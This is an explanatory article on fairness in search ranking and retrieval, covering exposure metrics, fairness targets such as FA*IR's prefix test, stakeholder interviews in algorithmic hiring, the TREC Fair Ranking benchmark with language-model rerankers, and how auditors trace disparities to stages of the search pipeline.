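# Fairness in Search Ranking and Retrieval: Diversity Constraints and the Sources of Unfair Exposure

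## How ranking distributes attention

Fairness in search ranking is a branch of information retrieval, the study of how computers find things in large collections. It concerns how a search system divides people's attention among the items it ranks, and so among the people and organisations behind them. An item can be a web page, a product, an image, a job candidate or a passage that a language model uses to write its answer. The searcher is the person who issues the query. The provider is the person or organisation that an item belongs to or represents, such as the shop behind a product, the author of an article or the candidate in a recruiter's search. Researchers propose standards for a fair division of attention, measure how far real rankings depart from them, and develop methods to bring rankings closer to them.

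### From collection to clicks

A web search engine uses crawlers, programs that follow links and copy the pages they find, and organises the copies in an index for fast lookup. In their survey *Fairness in Search Systems*, Fang, Singh and Tao (2024) note that crawlers may favour popular and heavily linked pages, which leaves small and new sites underrepresented before anyone types a query. Hiring sites and online shops instead search whatever their providers have uploaded.

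A search system first interprets the query and converts it into a form it can compare with the stored items, often a list of numbers. The result depends on the searcher's wording, and people tend to phrase queries to confirm what they already believe. A retrieval step then selects a pool of candidates for the final ordering, and items left out of this pool cannot be ranked. Because retrieval has to cover the whole index, it must be fast and use little computation, and some documents are much harder to retrieve than others. A more thorough model then gives each candidate a relevance score, which estimates how well the item answers the query, and the system sorts the pool by score.

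The searcher reads some of the list, clicks on a result or two and leaves. Those clicks become training data for the next version of the system. A missing click is ambiguous, because the searcher may have seen the item and passed over it or may never have seen it. An item that starts near the top collects clicks, which raise its score and keep it there. A disparity can therefore enter at any stage from the crawl to the clicks, and the finished list doesn't show which.

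### Ordering by probability of relevance

The sorting step usually follows the probability ranking principle, which orders items from most to least likely to be relevant. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (2023) describes it as by far the most common way of computing a ranking.

Sorting items by their probability of relevance maximizes the searcher's expected benefit. Suppose that a searcher looks at position i with probability v(i), which falls as i grows, and that item d is relevant with probability u(d). The expected benefit of a list is then the sum of v(position of d) × u(d) over all items. If a weaker item b is at position i and a stronger item a is lower down, at position j, swapping them changes the benefit by (v(i) − v(j)) × (u(a) − u(b)). Both factors are positive, so the swap always increases the benefit. The best list therefore has no such pairs, which means it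 is sorted by u. This holds for any v that falls with rank. Sorting also maximizes the expected number of relevant items in the top k, for any k.

The sum counts only what the searcher gains. Nothing in it stands for the interests of whoever is behind item a or item b.

The argument also depends on assumptions about the probabilities. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023) notes that the principle assumes relevance is unbiased and consistent, and that many fairness methods use the same relevance as a proxy for what an item deserves. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) accepts that sorting serves the searcher when the estimates are unbiased and certain, but argues that it treats people unfairly when the model's estimates of their merit are uncertain.

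*The Probability Ranking Principle in IR* (Robertson, 1977) identified a different weakness. It showed that the principle is valid only under certain assumptions, and Robertson thought the main problem was that it considers each document independently of the rest. Suppose 60 percent of the people who search for "python" want the programming language and 40 percent want the snake. Every good programming page has a relevance of 0.6 and every good snake page 0.4, so sorting by relevance fills the top ten with programming pages. This gives the maximum average of six relevant results, but the people who want the snake get none. Replacing one programming page with a snake page lowers the average to 5.8 and gives every searcher at least one relevant result.

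### Position bias and exposure

In practice v(i) falls fast. Searchers look at and click higher results more, whatever their quality, a tendency called position bias. Click counts alone cannot establish it, because the top results also tend to be better. Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, therefore altered the order of results on a major search engine and recorded how the clicks changed. Eye-tracking studies, which Fang and colleagues review, also show that people concentrate on the first few results and rarely examine the lower ones as closely.

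An item's exposure is the attention it can expect from its position in the ranking. In the notation above, the item at position i has exposure v(i), and a group's exposure is the total over its members. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, call exposure the scarce resource that ranking systems allocate. An applicant's chance of an interview, a host's chance of renting out a room and a writer's chance of being read all depend on it.

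*Fair ranking* (Patro, Porcaro and colleagues, 2022), a critical review of this literature, gives a small example of how sorting distributes attention. A gig-work platform ranks four workers for an employer. Workers A and B belong to a blue group, and C and D to a red group.

| Rank | Expected attention | Worker | Group | Relevance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | A | blue | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.25 | B | blue | 0.91 |
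| 3 | 0.125 | C | red | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | D | red | 0.89 |

The blue workers' mean score is 0.915 and the red workers' is 0.895, a difference of 0.02. The blue workers' total exposure is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, and the red workers' is 0.125 + 0.0625 = 0.1875, a quarter as much.

Sorting keeps the order of the scores but discards the distances between them. If C and D had scored 0.10 and 0.09, the red group would still have received 0.1875. The order makes little difference to the employer. The benefit formula gives 0.856 for the list and 0.841 for the same list reversed, a loss of 1.7 percent.

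Patro and colleagues specify that all four workers are in fact equally relevant to this employer, so the employer would not suffer even that small loss by reading the list from the bottom. The workers' scores differ only because the model was trained on biased historical data. The ranking turns a 0.02 error in the scores into a fourfold gap in exposure.

The example adapts an earlier one by Singh and Joachims. In theirs, three men with relevance 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 and three women with relevance 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75 apply for a software job. Attention falls off more gently, as 1/log(1 + rank). With logarithms to base 2, the men's average exposure is 0.71 and the women's is 0.39. Singh and Joachims describe this as 30 percent less exposure, which roughly matches the absolute difference of 0.32, but the women's average is about 45 percent lower than the men's. But the scores in their example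 are accurate. A relevance of 0.77 means that 77 percent of the employers who issue the query find that applicant relevant. Singh and Joachims add in a footnote that the men's small advantage might come from 3 percent of the employers being biased against women, but they set this aside as "not a problem we are addressing here".

Both lists show a small difference in score and a large difference in exposure, but the source of unfairness differs. This source is the stage or social process where the disparity first enters. For the four workers it is faulty training data, and for the six applicants it may be prejudiced employers. Better training data would help the red workers but would not address any prejudice among the employers.

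### Bias, fairness and diversity

Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, distinguish bias from unfairness, terms that people who write about search often use interchangeably. They define bias as a systematic deviation of data, a measurement or a model from its intended target, and one can report such a deviation without approving or disapproving of it. Fairness is a judgment, by some moral, legal or ethical standard, about how the system treats people. For example, the model is biased because it scores red workers 0.02 too low relative to blue ones. Saying that red workers should get more than a fifth of the available attention is a claim about fairness, and it needs an argument about what they are owed.

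Many biases raise no fairness problem. For example, a restaurant search is biased in a useful way if it favours nearby restaurants. A designer may also add one bias to offset another.

Diversification reorders the candidate pool so that the top results cover several topics, meanings or viewpoints, as with the snake page for "python". Diversification and fairness rules both tend to produce a more varied list, but Singh and Joachims insist that the motives behind them differ. Diversification serves only the searcher, using a better account of what the searcher wants. A fairness rule leaves that account unchanged and also recognizes the items' own claims to exposure.

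The difference also shows up in results. When the four workers are shown in the order A, C, B, D, the top two places hold one worker from each group, but the blue group still has twice the exposure of the red (0.625 against 0.3125). If every employer sees the same order, D is always last. Burke (2017) notes in *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation* that a system can achieve diverse lists by recommending the same "diverse" items to everyone, which does little for other providers.

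Burke's paper is also the usual starting point for asking whom a system should be fair to. It separates fairness to consumers, who in a search system are the searchers, from fairness to providers. A bank that recommends credit offers to its customers only has to consider fairness to consumers, because all the products are its own. Kiva, a site where members fund small loans to entrepreneurs, is mainly concerned with fairness to providers. Its lenders are in effect donors, and the concern is whether capital reaches the different lending partners fairly despite the donors' known preferences. A rental site can have both concerns, if it must treat both minority tenants and minority landlords equitably. Providers are in a weaker position than searchers in one respect, because they have to wait for a suitable searcher to turn up, while a searcher can try another query.

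*Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) makes the same distinction, using the terms "item-side" and "user-side", and adds platform owners, regulators and auditors to the interested parties. Image search also affects the people the pictures represent, who are on neither side. A searcher who looks up "CEO" may take the results as a rough sample of who runs companies. Fang and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Kay and colleagues, which found that image results for a range of occupations had gender bias and that such results affect what people believe about those occupations. Most research on fair ranking, though, is about providers.

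### From values in search engines to fair-ranking methods

Fang and colleagues trace the subject back to Robertson's 1977 paper on the ranking principle, which discussed objections by another researcher, Cooper. Robertson and Cooper described rankings that people would now call unfair, though neither used that word, and showed that such rankings can arise when someone applies the principle without checking its preconditions.

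Questions about the social effects of search ranking arose with the commercial web. In *Shaping the Web* (2000), Introna and Nissenbaum argued that search engines raise political as well as technical issues. They found that engines systematically excluded certain sites and types of sites, by design or by accident, and gave prominence to others. They doubted that market competition would correct this. *The Politics of Search*, a 2010 retrospective, credits them with introducing scholars to the political side of search.

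Much of the work that followed looked at the early stages of the system. Vaughan and Thelwall reported in 2004 that skewed crawling and indexing could bias a search engine before it ranked anything, and research from that decade found that Chinese web pages were under-indexed. In 2008 Azzopardi and Vinay proposed a way to measure how unequal a retrieval system makes documents' chances of being retrieved.

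From about 2017, computer scientists shifted the emphasis to the final list. They drew on research on fairness in machine learning and published algorithms that produce a ranking under an explicit fairness rule. Some rules set a minimum or maximum number of top places for a group. Others, such as those of Singh and Joachims, distribute exposure. Fang and colleagues count 7 papers on fairness in search published in 2014, 28 in 2017 and 58 in 2021.

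Most of these methods take a set of items with relevance scores and group labels and return a new order. Singh and Joachims state that they allocate exposure based on relevance, however it was estimated. Patro and colleagues say such methods make a "reducibility" assumption, that a fairness problem on a real platform reduces to ordering a given list, and warn that this leaves out much of what determines whether providers end up better off. A method of this kind could give the red and blue workers equal exposure, on average over many searches, without changing the model, which would still score C and D too low. It is unclear whether changing the list addresses what made it unfair and, if it doesn't, how much that matters to C and D, who would at least be seen.

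## Setting a fairness target and measuring the gap

In the four-worker example, C and D together get a quarter of the attention that A and B get. Whether this is unfair depends on how much C and D should get. A fairness target is the division of exposure or places that counts as correct under a fairness rule, and a fairness metric measures how far a ranking is from that target. Researchers have proposed several targets, and the same list can be unfair under two reasonable ones for opposite reasons.

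### The main targets

The simplest target is equal exposure for each group. Let E(G) be the average exposure of the items in group G. The group exposure ratio is E(blue) / E(red), and the target is a ratio of 1. The target doesn't use relevance scores, so errors in the scores cannot distort it. When Singh and Joachims applied it to their six job applicants, the list lost only about 0.4 percent of its value to employers. The loss was small because the men and women were almost equally relevant. If the women's relevance were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the rule would still produce the same ranking, and about every second applicant on it would be nearly useless to the employer.

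Making exposure proportional to relevance avoids that problem. If U(G) is a group's average relevance, the exposure-to-relevance ratio is [E(blue) / U(blue)] / [E(red) / U(red)], and the target is again 1. More relevant items still get more exposure, but a small difference in relevance no longer leads to a large difference in exposure. When Singh and Joachims sorted their applicants by relevance, the ratio was 1.75, so the men got 75 percent more exposure per unit of relevance than the women.

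Exposure alone does not earn anyone an income, so Singh and Joachims also considered a target for clicks. They estimate an item's chance of a click as its exposure times its relevance, and ask that each group's average click rate be proportional to its average relevance. If all items within each group are equally relevant, a group's click rate is E(G) × U(G). Dividing by U(G) leaves E(G), so the target becomes equal exposure even when one group is more relevant than another. Singh and Joachims notice the same result for individuals, where they doubt that the rule makes sense unless the system ranks at random.

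Another approach sets each group's target to its share of a reference population outside the ranking. For an image search on "CEO", that population might be actual chief executives, or the whole working population if the aim is to avoid discouraging anyone from the job. The arithmetic is the same for both, but only the first target reflects who currently holds the job.

Laws and company policies more often set a minimum. Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017) give two examples in *FA\*IR*: a US goal that 12 percent of federal agency workers be people with disabilities, and a Spanish rule that women make up at least 40 percent of candidates in larger voting districts. They turn such a minimum share, p, into a test on every prefix of a ranking, from the top one to the top k. A recruiter may stop reading anywhere, so a list that meets the minimum in its top forty can still fall short in the part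 the recruiter reads.

The test compares the list with one generated by a biased coin that picks a member of the protected group with probability p at each place. The chance of getting x or fewer members in the first i places is F(x; i, p), the cumulative binomial distribution. A list passes if F(x; i, p) > α for every i up to k, where x is the number of members in its first i places and α is the accepted risk of rejecting a fair list. With p = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the list needs at least one member of the group by place 4, two by place 7 and three by place 9.

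Testing every prefix gives a fair list many chances to fail. At these settings, a ten-place list generated by fair coin flips would fail at some prefix about 13 percent of the time, not 10 percent. Zehlike and colleagues therefore use a lower threshold for each prefix, 0.0207 for a list of 100 and 0.0096 for a list of 1,000.

All of these targets treat providers as wanting the same thing. Tu, Su and colleagues (2026) argue in *Equity vs. Equality* that a new brand may mainly want to be seen, while an established one cares more about sales. In their metric, each provider assigns a value v_e to a view and v_b to a sale. An item that the searcher examines with probability p, and that is relevant with probability r, brings its provider a gain of p × (r × v_b + v_e). The target is for each provider's total gain to be proportional to the gain it expects. Setting v_e to 1, v_b to 0 and the expected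 gain to average relevance gives exposure in proportion to relevance, so the older target is a special case. The values are hard to determine. Tu and colleagues suggest inferring them from prices, costs and the fees that providers would pay for promotion, but a fee depends on a provider's budget as well as its needs.

### One list, three results

For their paper on the prefix test, Zehlike and colleagues collected results from XING, a job site that recruiters in German-speaking countries use. In January 2017, a search for "economist" returned a woman in first place and men in the next nine places. Of the top forty people, 27 percent were women, so there were 11 women and 29 men. The table applies two metrics to this list, under the assumption from Singh and Joachims's example that attention falls as 1/log₂(1 + rank).

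| Metric | Result | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix test, p = 0.4, α = 0.1 | one woman in the first nine places, where the test requires two | too few women |
| Group exposure ratio, women to men, among the ten people | 2.54 | women get more than men |
| Group exposure ratio, women to men, among all forty, if nobody reads past the tenth | 0.74 | women get less than men |

The prefix test and the first exposure ratio disagree because the test counts the women in the list, while the ratio compares the exposure of the only woman, who has the best place, with that of the average man. *Fairness in Ranking*, a survey of the field by Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022), describes a further difference. Under the prefix test, a list that fails at any point is unfair, whatever comes later, while exposure metrics allow a good place to make up for a bad one.

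The two exposure ratios use the same formula on the same search but point in opposite directions, because the ten women whom the recruiter never sees count as zeros in the last row and are left out of the row above. Anyone who publishes such a ratio therefore needs to state which items it covers.

### What a target assumes about the scores

The choice of target also depends on what one thinks causes a gap in scores between groups. The survey by Zehlike and colleagues uses two positions that Friedler and colleagues described. The first, "what you see is what you get", holds that scores are close to the qualities they are meant to capture, so a gap in scores is a gap in merit. The second, "we are all equal", holds that groups do not differ in those underlying qualities, so a gap in scores is measurement error. The survey's example is the mathematics section of the SAT, a US university admissions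 test, on which white students averaged 534 and Black students 428 in 2015. An admissions officer can read this gap as a difference in readiness for university or as a sign of unequal schooling and test preparation, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which reading is right.

A designer who makes exposure proportional to relevance assumes the scores are accurate. Equal exposure makes sense if the designer treats the gap in scores between groups as error. To see what happens when the designer gets this wrong, suppose now that all four gig workers have a true relevance of 0.90, but the system scores the blue workers at 0.90 and the red workers at 0.72. Attention halves with each place, as before.

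| Ranking | Red group's share of exposure | Exposure-to-relevance ratio, recorded scores | Exposure-to-relevance ratio, true relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by recorded score | 20% | 3.20 | 4.00 |
| Exposure proportional to recorded score | 44.4% | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Equal exposure | 50% | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Proportional exposure gives the red workers 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.90), or 44.4 percent, of the exposure. That is far better than the 20 percent they get from sorting, but they should get 50 percent. The metric shows no unfairness because it divides by the same wrong scores that produced the ranking. If the designer switches to equal exposure, which is correct here, the metric moves away from 1 and wrongly indicates that the system favours the red group.

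The click target has the same problem. If the system predicts clicks from its own scores, the target reduces to equal exposure, and the red workers get their 50 percent by luck. If it counts real clicks, employers click on red workers as often as their true relevance of 0.90 warrants. Dividing those clicks by the system's score of 0.72 makes the red group look as if it gets more clicks than it deserves, so its target share is again 44.4 percent.

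Now suppose that 0.72 is accurate and the red workers really do suit fewer employers. Then the proportional share is 44.4 percent, and equal exposure gives the red group more than its relevance warrants. The recorded scores are identical in both cases, so the designer needs evidence from outside the list to determine which case applies.

Most papers that propose a fairness metric state which judgments they assume or leave to the user. *Equity of Attention* (Biega, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018) assumes that system scores are proportional to true relevance, and recommends equal attention when someone suspects a bias in the ranking but cannot confidently correct it. In the paper on the prefix test, Zehlike and colleagues write that their algorithm cannot determine whether a group's low placement is justified. They expect the user to have decided that it is not, and to supply p.

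Some gaps don't fit either view. Zehlike and colleagues mention pilots, whom an airline might rank by hours in the air. If Black pilots get fewer chances to fly, they accumulate fewer hours. The recorded hours are correct, but they may still understate how well these pilots fly. Even where they don't, the pilots have lost experience through no fault of their own. An airline that wants to address this needs to decide what it owes people for past disadvantage, as well as how well hours measure skill.

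### Whether relevance measures what a provider deserves

Proportional exposure has a further problem, which is that even accurate relevance scores may not reflect what a provider deserves. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* argues that relevance has been used to measure worthiness because it is convenient, and asks whose interests worthiness should reflect. A job seeker benefits from attention by employers who are likely to hire, while an employer benefits from seeing qualified people who are likely to stay. A score that predicts one of these benefits may not predict the other, and scores based on clicks reflect only the searcher's side.

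The paper then sets five criteria that inferred relevance should meet before anyone divides exposure by it:

- Credibility: items with higher true relevance get higher scores.
- Consistency: the scores settle down as the system collects more data.
- Stability: retraining the same model with different random settings gives similar scores.
- Comparability: ratios between scores match ratios between true values. An item that is twice as relevant should have twice the score.
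- Availability: every item has an unbiased score, and the scores have the same distribution as the true values.

Sorting needs little more than credibility. Proportional exposure needs comparability too, because it uses the sizes of the scores and not just their order.

To test whether scores learned from clicks meet the criteria, the researchers simulated a search system on three datasets of 50,000 items. Two were synthetic, with relevance drawn from a normal or a Pareto distribution, and one consisted of Wikipedia articles for a single query. The simulated searchers saw only the top ten results and examined higher ones more often. A model learned relevance from their clicks over 500 rounds, with a correction for position bias. The researchers repeated the simulation with ten random seeds.

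The scores passed on credibility, consistency and stability in all three datasets but failed on comparability for individual items. The threshold was a rank correlation of at least 0.3 between true and inferred relevance, and the results were 0.09 on the normal data, 0.23 on the Pareto data and 0.27 on the Wikipedia articles. Even the credibility result is weak. Median scores rose with each grade of true relevance, but the scores of different grades overlapped considerably, and a correlation of 0.09 means that the scores gave very little information about any particular item.

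The scores also failed on availability everywhere, but this result deserves less weight. Although the model scored every item, it failed because its scores were distributed differently from the true labels. The paper acknowledges that this is unsurprising, since the scores were continuous and the labels came in a few grades.

Inferred relevance was more accurate for group averages than for individuals. On the Wikipedia data, the ratio between the two groups' average relevance was 1.04 with true relevance and 1.02 with inferred relevance. On the synthetic data, both ratios were close to 1. As a result, the fairness metrics barely changed. The exposure-to-relevance ratio was 3.420 with true relevance and 3.407 with inferred relevance on the normal data, and 2.180 and 2.210 on the Pareto data. These differences were statistically significant only when the researchers paired the runs by random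 seed.

This result is weak evidence that group metrics are safe when individual scores are poor, because the simulation's design made the errors likely to average out. The two synthetic groups were equally relevant, and the searchers clicked according to position and relevance, never according to group. Nothing pushed one group's scores down the way biased training data pushes down the red workers' scores. Making one group much smaller than the other did produce larger errors in the metric. On the Pareto data, it was then off by up to about 0.1 in either direction, and at some proportions the system looked fairer than it was.

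### What people in hiring asked for

Most fairness metrics come from researchers, and few researchers have asked the people affected which target they would choose. Kaya and Bogers (2025), in *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, interviewed 40 people connected to Jobindex, a Danish recruitment agency that runs the country's largest job portal. Its recruiters search a database of more than 160,000 CVs, and a recommender system suggests candidates to them. The interviewees were 9 job seekers, 10 recruiters, 16 other agency employees and 5 representatives of hiring companies.

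When asked what fairness meant, most interviewees first talked about qualifications. They said anyone with the skills in the job advertisement should have the same chance, whatever their age, gender or origin. This principle is about individuals, and many interviewees saw no further problem as long as the candidates were qualified. When shown a hypothetical list for an IT management job with only men near the top, several suggested innocent explanations, such as better qualifications or the recruiter's search terms.

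The participants' answers changed when Kaya and Bogers asked how they would check a list of 20 suggested candidates. Many now wanted to compare the list with the pool of qualified people. One recruiter thought 18 women on a list of 20 would be a problem if the pool was evenly split. A job seeker pointed out that most nurses are women, so a list of nurses that was half men would over-represent men. Only one of the 40 participants fully supported equal quotas, and a company representative thought they might be necessary in some fields.

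Kaya and Bogers translate this into conditional demographic parity, which requires that a qualified candidate's chance of making the list not depend on gender or any other protected attribute. This is a reference-population target whose population is the qualified pool. Kaya and Bogers warn that the judgement of who is qualified can itself be unfair, for instance where women have had less access to the expected education and experience. In the gig-work example, if the platform counted workers as qualified only at a recorded score of 0.80 or more, neither red worker would be in the pool, and a list with no red workers would match the pool perfectly.

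Several wishes had nothing to do with exposure, so a ranking metric for candidates does not cover them. Three job seekers wanted employers to explain rejections. Others wanted honest advertisements so that they would not waste time on jobs they could not get. Two sales managers wanted small companies to receive candidates as good as those sent to large ones.

The evidence is limited to one agency in one country, and seven of the nine job seekers were men. Still, the interviewees' preferences conflict with much of the technical work. They saw qualification as a threshold and wanted equal treatment for everyone above it. They asked for neither equal exposure nor exposure in proportion to a score.

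### Fairness to individuals over many searches

A group can receive its full share of attention while one of its members gets almost none. This is hard to avoid in a single list, because two equally good items cannot share first place. Biega and colleagues therefore add up attention over a series of searches. If A_i is the total attention item i has received and R_i is its total relevance, equity of attention requires A_i / R_i to be the same for all items. They measure unfairness as the sum of |A_i − R_i| over all items, after scaling attention and relevance to make them comparable.

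Suppose two photographers are equally relevant to ten searches, and first place gets 70 percent of the attention in each search while second place gets the rest. If the order never changes, one photographer collects 7 units of attention and the other 3, though each should get 5. The unfairness is the sum of the two differences, 2 + 2 = 4. If the photographers alternate in first place, the unfairness is 0, although attention is still unequal within each list.

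Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, see a problem with adding up across different queries. A system could make up for a shortage of exposure on one query with exposure on another where the item is less suitable, such as showing a wedding photographer to people who want passport photos. They measure each query separately and assume that the system can show different orders to different people who issue it. An item's expected exposure is its average over those orders, weighted by how often the system uses each one:

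ε(d) = Σ P(order) × γ^(rank of d − 1)

The target gives items of the same relevance the same expected exposure. For m relevant items, this is the average exposure of the top m places, (1 − γ^m) / (m(1 − γ)), where γ is the probability that a searcher continues from one result to the next. With γ = 0.5 and two relevant items, each should get 0.75. A fixed order gives them 1 and 0.5, a squared error of 0.125. Tossing a coin for first place gives each an expected exposure of 0.75, which reduces the error to zero.

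The squared distance between actual exposure ε and target exposure ε* splits into three parts, ‖ε‖² − 2ε·ε* + ‖ε*‖². The first part, disparity, grows as exposure becomes more concentrated. The second measures how much exposure goes to relevant items, and the third is fixed for a given query. Diaz and colleagues separate the first two because either is easy to optimise alone. Shuffling the entire collection for every search gives the lowest possible disparity but makes the search engine useless. A fixed list with all the relevant items at the top does very well on relevance, but its disparity is as high as that of a list with the same items at the bottom.

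Both metrics still depend on estimates of relevance. If the system rates one photographer's relevance too low, equity of attention will give that photographer too little attention.

### The TREC Fair Ranking benchmark

To compare systems, researchers need shared data with group labels and relevance judgements. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which organises common tests for search technology, provided such data in its Fair Ranking track. Samuel, Van Durme and Yang (2026) describe and use the 2022 edition in *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?*. Its documents are English Wikipedia articles. Each query consists of keywords for the subject of a WikiProject, a group of volunteer editors who look after articles on one topic. An article is relevant if that project has tagged it. The labels include the location of an article's subject and of its sources, the gender and occupation of biography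 subjects, and the article's age, popularity and presence in other languages.

The track measures fairness by attention-weighted rank fairness (AWRF):

AWRF = 1 − d_JS(exposure shares, target shares)

The exposure shares show how a list divides attention among groups. The target averages each group's share of the relevant articles and its share of the world population. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, d_JS, between these two distributions is 0 when they are identical and at most 1, so a list that matches the target exactly has an AWRF of 1. The track computes a system's final score by multiplying its AWRF by its nDCG, a standard measure of ranking quality that gives more weight to higher positions.

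When there are only two groups, AWRF can be high even if one group receives much less exposure than its target. The only woman in the XING list for "economist" receives 22 percent of the exposure, little more than half of a 40 percent target for women. The list also fails the prefix test, yet its AWRF is 0.97.

Samuel and colleagues used the benchmark to examine rerankers, models that reorder a candidate pool. Some recent rerankers write out their reasoning about a document before judging it. This might improve fairness by making a model weigh context more carefully, or harm it by producing confident justifications for the model's biases. The study compared three reasoning and three non-reasoning models, each reordering the top 500 candidates, and scored the first ten results. None of the instructions mentioned fairness.

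The table shows two of their settings. For the ordinary pool, a language model rewrote the keywords as natural queries, and BM25, a keyword-matching formula, then retrieved the articles. For the near-ideal pool, the researchers used the benchmark's relevance judgements to place relevant articles near the top.

| Reranker | Reasoning | nDCG, ordinary pool | AWRF, ordinary pool | nDCG, near-ideal pool | AWRF, near-ideal pool |
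|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial order) | – | 0.540 | 0.336 | 0.886 | 0.352 |
| RankZephyr | no | 0.760 | 0.338 | 0.972 | 0.353 |
| RankLLaMA | no | 0.526 | 0.337 | 0.825 | 0.345 |
| MonoT5 | no | 0.721 | 0.343 | 1.000 | 0.345 |
| ReasonRank | yes | 0.712 | 0.338 | 1.000 | 0.350 |
| Qwen3-Reranker | yes | 0.617 | 0.337 | 0.923 | 0.350 |
| Rank1 | yes | 0.721 | 0.344 | 0.996 | 0.348 |

Relevance varies widely, but AWRF hardly changes. Samuel and colleagues conclude that reasoning neither improves nor harms fairness. They suggest several explanations: developers trained all six models only to judge relevance, the articles often do not mention the attributes in question, and a reranker cannot add variety that the pool lacks.

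The results support a weaker conclusion, because the statistical test treated two AWRF scores as equivalent if they differed by less than 0.05, about three times the gap between the highest and lowest scores in the table. AWRF may also be unable to detect much difference between models on lists this short. The overall score is near 0.35, yet the scores for single attributes in the near-ideal setting mostly lie between 0.8 and 0.97. Samuel and colleagues note that the overall score is not an average of these. If it compares combinations of attributes, ten articles can cover only a few of them, and every model will score low whatever its output. The models also have at most 8 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

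Every model scored lowest on the location of an article's subject, where the best score was 0.829, compared with 0.959 for presence in other languages. Samuel and colleagues suggest that a model which sees only text has little information about location when the text does not mention a place.

They also find the reasoning models slightly fairer on single attributes, but this finding uses the final score, which is AWRF multiplied by nDCG. Much of the apparent fairness advantage therefore comes from higher relevance. On subject location, Rank1 scored 0.829 and RankLLaMA 0.722. Dividing each score by the model's nDCG leaves an AWRF of roughly 0.83 for Rank1 and 0.88 for RankLLaMA, which reverses the order.

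### What goes wrong in measuring

Every exposure metric relies on a guess about how people read. In their survey, Zehlike and colleagues report no consensus on how to define exposure. Some researchers assume that attention falls geometrically down the ranking, while others assume it falls logarithmically. In the gig worker example, the blue workers get four times as much exposure as the red workers if attention halves at each place, but only 1.75 times as much with the logarithmic formula.

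The two formulas differ even more further down the ranking. The twentieth result gets 23 percent of the attention of the first under the logarithmic formula, and about two millionths under halving. One of the Danish recruiters said that distraction sets in around the twentieth CV, which fits neither figure well. Diaz and colleagues also include the possibility that searchers stop once they have found what they want, so that an item's exposure depends on the quality of the items above it. If searchers continue to the next result half the time, the second place gets half the exposure of the first. If half of them also stop because the first result satisfied them, the second place gets a quarter. A platform can reduce the guesswork by running experiments on its own users, as Singh and Joachims recommend, but outside auditors usually cannot.

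Group labels are another weak point because few systems record gender or ethnicity, so researchers often guess. In the XING data, they inferred gender from first names and profile pictures, and a dataset of research papers in the survey also uses inferred author genders. Random errors make a gap look smaller than it is. If two groups are the same size and 10 percent of the labels in each are wrong, each measured group includes some members of the other, and the difference in average exposure shrinks by a fifth. For Singh and Joachims's six applicants, the true exposure ratio of 1.8 between men and women would appear on average as about 1.6. But errors in guesses from names are unlikely to be random. They may be more common for some nationalities, and the measured gap could then be too large or too small.

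The way a study handles missing group labels can also affect the gap it measures. The simulation on click-based relevance compared European Wikipedia articles with all others, including those with no recorded location. Any difference between the groups was therefore partly a difference between articles with and without location data. Averaging over queries can also hide disparities, since those in opposite directions may cancel out.

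Finally, nobody can judge the relevance of every item. The same simulation used a dataset that lists only relevant articles, and treated all others as irrelevant. The 2022 benchmark similarly relies on WikiProject editors' tags, with some strange results. For the query "basic overview of sailing and types of sailboats", the near-ideal ranking includes several people and an organisation called Brandworkers International.

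Missing relevance judgements can also shift the target. Suppose 100 articles are relevant to a query, half about Europe and half about Africa, and the editors have tagged all the European articles but only 40 of the African ones. The African share of the known relevant articles is then 40 out of 90, or 44.4 percent. A system that matches this share gets a perfect score on that part of the target, and the ten untagged articles count as irrelevant wherever it ranks them. In 2021, Kırnap and colleagues proposed a way to estimate fairness metrics from incomplete judgements. Their method helps evaluate a finished system, but *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* points out that it does not supply the missing scores an algorithm would need to divide exposure fairly.

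## Tracing the gap to its source

An auditor can trace a gap to its source by comparing measurements from different stages of the search. Suppose a company wants women to get 50 percent of the exposure when recruiters search its database, and finds that they get 24 percent. The candidate pool for these searches was 30 percent women. The makeup of the pool accounts for 20 of the 26 missing percentage points, and the ranking accounts for the other 6.

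The same subtraction works for any stage where an auditor can measure a group's share both before and after. If the auditor can't measure one of the two, they have to experiment, usually by changing one thing and holding the rest fixed.

| Stage | Bias | Test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Sampling bias: some groups are missing or rare | Compare group shares in the collection with an outside population |
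| Index | Coverage bias: crawlers skip some sites | Take a list of sites from another source and look each one up |
| Query and suggestions | Wording bias: the words favour one group | Run queries that differ in one word, or compare suggestions for similar people |
| Retrieval | Retrievability bias: some items rarely enter the pool | Run many queries and count how often each item appears |
| Ranking | Ranking bias: the order favours one group | Compare shares of the pool with shares of exposure, then check outcomes at equal scores |
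| Clicks | Feedback bias: past positions and searchers' prejudices shape future scores | Shuffle results for some searchers and compare click rates at the same position |

### Separating the input from the ranking

Kulshrestha, Eslami and colleagues (2018), in *Search bias quantification*, extend a method they first published in 2017. Each item i has a score s_i for the property under study, such as its political lean. The input bias is the average score of the n items that match the query:

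input bias = (s_1 + … + s_n) / n

This is what a searcher would see on average if the system showed matching items at random. The output bias gives more weight to the top of the list. If B(i) is the average score of the first i results, then for a list of r results:

output bias = (B(1) + B(2) + … + B(r)) / r

The first result counts towards all of these averages and the last towards only one, so in a list of 20 the first has a weight of 18 percent and the last 0.25 percent. The ranking bias is the output bias minus the input bias. If s_i is 1 for women and 0 for men, the input bias is women's share of the pool and the output bias is their share of exposure. The ranking bias in the recruiting example is therefore −0.06.

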